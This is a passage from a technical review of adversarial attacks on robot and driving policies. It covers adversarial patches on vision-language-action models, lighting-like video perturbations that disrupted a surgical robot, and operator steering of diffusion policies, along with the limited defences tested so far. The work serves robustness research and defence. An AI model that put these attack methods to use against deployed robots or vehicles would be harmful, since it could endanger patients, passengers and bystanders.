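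With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the car might detect the sign. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks with this requirement, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even though those attackers knew the network's weights.

Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks on real cars, however. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the stickers fooled only one car, which did have memory. Poor transfer from research detectors to unknown commercial ones is a simpler explanation for most of the 28 failures. An attacker with the software from one of these cars might do much better.

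The tests were also slow, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. They drove on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the approach takes 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the camera had roughly seven times as many chances to detect the sign. An attack that failed in these tests might work at higher speeds. Because the experiment measured the dashboard display, it does not show whether any of the cars would have braked.

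### When a perception error reaches the wheels

The same memory that defeats hiding attacks makes it easier to plant a false sign. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers the first detection. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time on each chance would almost never hide a real sign, but would produce a false one on 65% of approaches. Whether memory protects a car therefore depends on which error is more dangerous. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, while detecting a false one can cause sudden braking in traffic.

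A perception error doesn't affect the car's motion much when it is brief, when the car still has time to correct it, or when another source of information contradicts it. This was the case in most of the stop-sign attacks. The error does affect the car's motion when the network is wrong throughout the stretch of road where the car has to respond, when the errors all point in the same direction, or when no other part of the car can detect that the command is wrong. Examples include the lane-centring patches and the patches that stopped the CARLA drivers.

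Similar improvements in a detector from attention can therefore affect driving a great deal or hardly at all. If an attention mechanism reduced an attack's success from 98% to 90% of frames in the decisive stretch, the chance of ten independent misses in a row would fall from 82% to 35%. A larger reduction, from 60% to 50%, would only lower that chance from 0.6% to 0.1%. An improvement at distances where the car can no longer stop would raise the detector's average score without preventing any violations.

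## Trials on robot arms with transformer and diffusion policies

In the driving tests, a tracker, a rule or a remembered sign often corrected the camera network's mistakes. Recent robot arms often lack this correction because one large network turns camera images directly into movements. Many of these networks rely heavily on attention, and researchers have attacked them both on physical robots and in simulators.

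### How pictures and instructions become movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera picture and an instruction, such as "place the bread in the basket", and outputs a movement. OpenVLA, an openly available model that many attackers have chosen as their target, works in stages. A vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector. A projector converts these vectors into tokens that a language model can process alongside the words of the instruction. The language model's output then becomes seven numbers, which move, rotate and open or close the gripper. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the computation as

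$$a = f_{\text{act}}\Big(f_{\text{llm}}\big(\big[\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\,\big]\big)\Big)$$

where x is the picture, c is the instruction, and the four functions are the encoder, the projector, the language model and the final step that produces the action a.

The vision encoder uses self-attention between image patches. In the language model, attention also connects the words of the instruction to the image tokens, which is how "bread" becomes linked to a place in the picture. An adversarial patch can interfere with either step.

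A diffusion policy produces a short sequence of actions in much the same way as an image generator produces a picture. It starts with random numbers $A^K$ in place of the actions and removes the noise in K steps:

$$A^{k-1} = D_k\big(A^k,\ c_t\big), \qquad k = K, \dots, 1$$

Here $c_t$ combines the features of the current picture with readings such as the robot's joint positions, and $A^0$ is the finished sequence. The denoiser D uses the picture's features at every denoising step. Attention is optional, since both D and the image encoder can be convolutional.

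Some policies mix these designs. π0 is a VLA model that generates its actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) uses attention to predict a sequence of actions at once.

### Several actions from one look

A policy that plans a sequence of actions usually executes several of them before it processes another image. This saves computation and smooths movement, but it delays error correction.

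The linear model of a car shows how much this can matter. That car removed a fifth of its reported distance from the lane centre at every frame. Suppose it now plans eight frames ahead from one picture, expecting each step to remove a fifth of what remains. Over the eight frames it removes $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%, of the distance it saw:

$$x(t+8) = 0.17\,x(t) - 0.83\,e(t)$$

Longer plans make brief perception errors almost as harmful as lasting ones. With a longer plan, a one-metre error in a single frame moves the car 0.83 metres, compared with 0.20 metres when the car processes every frame. Errors that alternate in sign from one processed frame to the next move it about 0.71 metres instead of 0.11. A constant one-metre error moves it one metre in both cases.

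They also have one advantage. The policy uses only one frame in eight, so an attack on a single random frame usually has no effect. This does not weaken a patch that stays in view. Neither the surgical trials nor the patch studies described below compared different numbers of actions per observation, so the size of the effect on real arms is unknown.

### 620 trials with a surgical robot

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested ACT, π0 and a diffusion policy on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In the debridement task, the robot picked up a piece of foam from a soft, flesh-like model and dropped it into a container. In the suturing task, it inserted a needle into a model of a wound. Each policy learned from 80 human demonstrations of debridement or 100 of suturing. Surgeons do not yet use such policies on patients.

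The attacker knew the policy's weights and could alter the video on its way across the network, but could not change the robot's joint readings or send it commands. Jin and colleagues tried three kinds of disturbance. One was a fixed perturbation, computed in advance and added to every frame. Another was PGD, run separately on each frame. For the third, they trained a network to alter each frame in a way that resembles a change in brightness, contrast or gamma (the relation between stored values and displayed brightness). The table gives success rates when the attacker simply wanted to disrupt the task, with ten trials for each figure:

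| Condition | Debridement: ACT | Diffusion | π0 | Suturing: ACT | Diffusion | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Random noise | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed perturbation | 60% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| PGD on each frame | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lighting-like change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the first set of trials and a second, in which the attacker tried to steer the robot, average success fell from 72% to 11%. Jin and colleagues report this drop of 61 percentage points as a 61% reduction. Random noise left average success at 67%. With ten trials per figure, chance could explain a fall from 90% to 60%, but not a fall to zero in all six combinations.

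The random noise is a fair control for PGD but a poor one for the lighting-like changes, which altered the picture more. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, pictures with random noise scored at least 0.94, while those with lighting-like changes scored as low as 0.68. Jin and colleagues report no trials with random lighting changes of the same size, so part of the damage may come from unfamiliar lighting rather than from an adversarial choice of lighting.

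PGD was also too slow for a live attack on π0 and the diffusion policy, where it needed three to five seconds per frame, compared with about a tenth of a second for ACT. The lighting-like changes took at most 20 milliseconds, fast enough for video at thirty frames a second. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of attacked debridement and pressed a key when something looked wrong. Under PGD, which visibly slowed the video, they took 1.8 seconds on average, and the corresponding deviation from the gripper's normal path was 12 millimetres. The figures were 5.2 seconds and 43 millimetres under the lighting-like changes, and 6.3 seconds and 12 millimetres under the fixed perturbation. A surgeon might notice sooner, but 43 millimetres is a large error in an operation.

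The steering trials show that an attack can make a policy fail without controlling how the arm moves. PGD cut success to zero in five of the six combinations, yet it barely moved the targeted joint in the chosen direction and sometimes moved it the other way. The lighting-like changes shifted each action in the chosen direction by 1.9% to 4.6% in debridement and by 0.2% to 0.7% in suturing, where the model wound resisted the needle. These small shifts added up over many steps, as the linear model predicts for errors that keep the same sign.

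### Five patch studies on VLA models

Between October 2025 and November 2026, five research groups tested patches against VLA models, mostly in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten household-style tasks for a robot arm.

The five attacks differ in what the attacker knows and wants. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that disrupts the encoder's description of the picture and its match with the instruction. Making it requires only the encoders' weights. Lu and colleagues optimised one patch on OpenVLA and tested it on policies they had not used to make it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the first frames of a task and must then leave the patch unchanged. *Hidden in Plain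 Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents patches that look like ordinary pictures, including a version made by observing only the actions the policy returned. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) associated a patch with an object the robot had to handle and tested it on five policies.

The table gives average success rates. The percentages are from the simulator unless it mentions a real arm:

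| Study | Setting | Attacker's access | Success, clean → attacked | With a random or harmless patch | Transfer to other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Simulator | Encoder weights | OpenVLA 75% → 0%; π0 85% → 54% | OpenVLA 53%; π0 81% | From base model to fine-tuned version only: π0 85% → 76% |
| Lu and colleagues | Simulator; small real-arm test | Full access to OpenVLA | OpenVLA 77% → 1% | OpenVLA 72% | OpenVLA-OFT 98% → 6%; π0 92% → 86% |
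| Wang and colleagues | Simulator and real arm | Partial model access, first frames only | Real arm 72% → 12% and 58% → 8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Han and colleagues | Simulator; real-arm demonstration | Full access, or returned actions only | OpenVLA 77% → 0%, or 14% with actions only | OpenVLA 61% | Between versions of OpenVLA: 77% → 0%, or 21% with actions only |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulator; real-robot demonstration | Full access to FastWAM | FastWAM 96% → 33% | FastWAM 62% | Four unseen policies: 93–99% → 26–50% |

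OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA. FastWAM is a world action model, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do.

The column for random patches matters because a coloured square can disturb a robot without any optimisation. OpenVLA lost 21 percentage points to a random patch in Xu and colleagues' experiment and 5 points to one of the same size in Lu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches might sometimes hide objects, whereas Lu and colleagues positioned theirs to avoid this. The difference in performance between random and optimised patches therefore measures an attack better than the total fall from clean performance. By this measure, Liu and colleagues' patch lowered FastWAM's performance by 30 points and that of four policies the attacker had never used by 38 to 56. The difference was smaller for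 FastWAM because even a random patch severely disturbed it.

The best evidence with a printed patch comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Successes fell from 36 to 6 in one task and from 29 to 4 in the other. They report no trials with a random printed square. In the simulator, such squares lowered OpenVLA's success rate by far less than the 50 to 60 percentage points lost here, so distraction alone is an unlikely explanation. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a real arm, and every attempt under attack failed. Han and colleagues' arm stopped when their patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This links the stopping to the patch, but not specifically to its optimised content.

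### How far patches transfer between robot policies

How well a single attack transfers between models depends greatly on the test. Lu and colleagues' patch, made on OpenVLA, lowered π0's success only from 92% to 86%. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the same attack on FastWAM and placed the patch near the task's objects, π0's success fell from 93% to 49%, while a random patch lowered it to 76%. Han and colleagues tried the attack on π0-FAST, a relative of π0, and success fell from about 86% to 74%, while a harmless patch lowered it to 79%. The model used to build the patch and the patch's position therefore matter as much as the attack's formula.

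Lu and colleagues explain transfer with a linear approximation. If the target's features are roughly a matrix A times the features of the attacker's own model, then a patch that shifts the attacker's features by Δz must shift the target's by at least

$$\|\Delta g\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon_E$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon_E$ limits the error of the approximation. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. This makes transfer plausible, but the bound is weak. If A nearly cancels even one direction, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. A shift in features also need not change the action.

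In the surgical trials, the lighting-like attack built using ACT also disrupted π0 in suturing, while the fixed perturbation transferred poorly. Neither attack transferred well from debridement to suturing. Fixed patches often transferred between tasks in LIBERO, where the robot and much of the scenery stay the same.

Liu and colleagues' patch also affected one stage of a task more than others. In six tasks where the robot handles two objects, they associated the patch with the second object. Only 7 of 300 attempts across the five policies succeeded, but the robot had handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failures, which a single success rate would not show. Liu and colleagues did not report results for a random patch in this test, so they cannot separate the effect of the patch's content from the effect of its position.

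### Steering a diffusion policy over time

Making a robot fail is easier than steering it somewhere else. The SEBA experiment tracked only the command sent to one motor, whereas *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured where the robot ended up.

The researchers prepared a few disturbances in advance, each of which pushed a diffusion policy's planned movement in a particular direction. A person watched the robot and switched between these disturbances. The tasks were pushing a block on a flat surface, flying a simulated drone, navigating a simulated building and driving a small physical robot on wheels. None involved a real arm. In all 40 trials of each task, the operators reached a target they had chosen.

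This powerful attacker had full knowledge of the policy, could access the video feed and could alter a quarter of each picture by up to 64/255. Yet in the simulated building, individual disturbances shifted the planned movement in the intended direction in only 66% to 70% of sampled views. The operators succeeded because they could see the robot drift and correct it. In the block-pushing task, holding one disturbance throughout let the sideways drift grow, while switching between several kept it small. Feedback therefore helps both the policy and an attacker who can watch the result.

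Using more denoising steps did not stop the attack. When Yin and colleagues raised the number of steps from 3 to 20 in the block-pushing task, the disturbance moved the planned actions by about the same amount, 140 pixels with 3 steps and 152 with 20. This fits the formula, in which the altered features guide every step.

Yin and colleagues also tried the more obvious attack of making the policy act as if its goal were elsewhere, but the policy reached the attacker's target in none of 160 trials. The block-pushing policy had learned to reach only one goal, so it failed even without an attack when they actually moved the goal. They could still steer it there one short movement at a time, so an attacker can send a policy to places it has not learned to reach on its own.

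### What the attacks reveal about attention

Optimised patches disturb attention in VLA models. Xu and colleagues compared OpenVLA's attention maps with no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch in the corner of the picture. The random patch left the maps largely unchanged. With the optimised patch, the instruction's words attended mainly to the corner, and much less to the robot and the objects, in both the first and the last layer. The attack's objective did not include attention, so the shift was a side effect.

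Other attackers targeted attention directly, as Lovisotto and colleagues had done with image classifiers, but their results were mixed. Lu and colleagues trained their patch with a term that rewards drawing attention from the words that matter most for the action. Removing this term raised the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT under attack only from 61.5% to 62.5%, or four more successes in 400 attempts. Removing the terms that shift the encoder's features raised it to 85.8%, so corrupted features account for most of this attack's effect.

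Wang and colleagues found a larger role for attention. They used attention maps to find influential regions, and trained the patch to move the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from the objects they name. Without the training to move attention, the average failure rate in the simulator fell from 81% to 64%. Choosing the region by attention also worked better than choosing it at random. However, they describe the shift in attention as a proxy, not a causal explanation of the policy's decision. A patch that moves attention also changes the features that later layers receive, and either change could cause the failure.

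The strongest of these attacks across different policies, by Liu and colleagues, has no attention term and targets the last internal representation before the action. With the same source model, patch size and placement, their patch lowered average success more than Lu and colleagues' method on all five policies. This suggests that manipulating the attention weights is one of several ways to cause a wrong action, and not always the most effective.

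Policies that rely heavily on attention still failed in all these trials, but this doesn't show that attention causes the weakness, because nobody tested a matched policy without it. VLA models also differ from smaller policies in size, training data and use of language. Yin and colleagues' results count against blaming attention alone. Three of their four tasks used a convolutional image encoder, and the operators steered those policies as reliably as the drone's policy, whose encoder included a transformer. In the surgical trials, PGD and the lighting-like changes reduced all three policies' success rates to zero, so weaker attacks would have allowed a better comparison of the designs.

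Training may matter more than the type of policy. Xu and colleagues found that their adversarial patches often resembled a robot arm, and suggest that the encoders rely too much on how the arm looks because it appears in so many training images. π0, the most robust of their three models, had learned from a wrist camera as well as a fixed one. This fits the explanation, but π0 also differs from OpenVLA in many other ways.

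### Defences and their cost

The defences tested so far restore only part of the lost performance, and some lower it further:

| Defence | Policy | Attack | Success under attack, before → after | Success without attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ACT, debridement | Fixed perturbation | 60% → 80% | Not reported |
| JPEG compression | ACT, debridement | PGD | 0% → 30% | Not reported |
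| JPEG compression | ACT, debridement | Lighting-like change | 0% → 0% | Not reported |
| Adversarial training | ACT, debridement | Fixed perturbation | 60% → 30% | 90% → 30% |
| Adversarial training | ACT, debridement | PGD | 0% → 20% | 90% → 30% |
| Adversarial training | ACT, debridement | Lighting-like change | 0% → 0% | 90% → 30% |
| Encoder fine-tuning | OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues' patch | 0% → 34% | 75% → 73% |
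| JPEG compression | OpenVLA | Wang and colleagues' patch | 19% → 21% | Not reported |
| Blurring | OpenVLA | Wang and colleagues' patch | 19% → 20% | Not reported |

Compression discards fine detail, so it can remove a faint perturbation but not a patch or a change in lighting, which do not depend on fine detail. In some cases, compression failed even without an adaptive attack. Its success against the fixed perturbation is less certain, because Jin and colleagues do not describe an attack that took the compression into account.

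Adversarial training did more harm than good in the surgical task. Without an attack, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in only three of ten trials, mostly because it grasped imprecisely. Under the fixed perturbation, it did worse than the undefended policy. Jin and colleagues used the mildest of three training settings because the stronger ones lowered clean performance further. Lechner and colleagues found a similar conflict between robustness and clean performance in a robot that follows people.

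Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning took much less computation. They trained only OpenVLA's encoder, so that its output for a picture with a patch matched the original encoder's output for the same picture without one. This lowered success without an attack by about 1.5 percentage points and made random patches almost harmless. Under two earlier attacks designed for OpenVLA, success rose from about 3% to 22% and 39%. On the longest tasks, however, the defended model succeeded in only 9% of attempts under Xu and colleagues' patch, compared with 51% without an attack.

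The training used many intermediate versions of the patch, which should make the encoder less dependent on one pattern. But Xu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new patches against the finished encoder. If they reused the old patches, an adaptive attacker could probably lower the 34% further.
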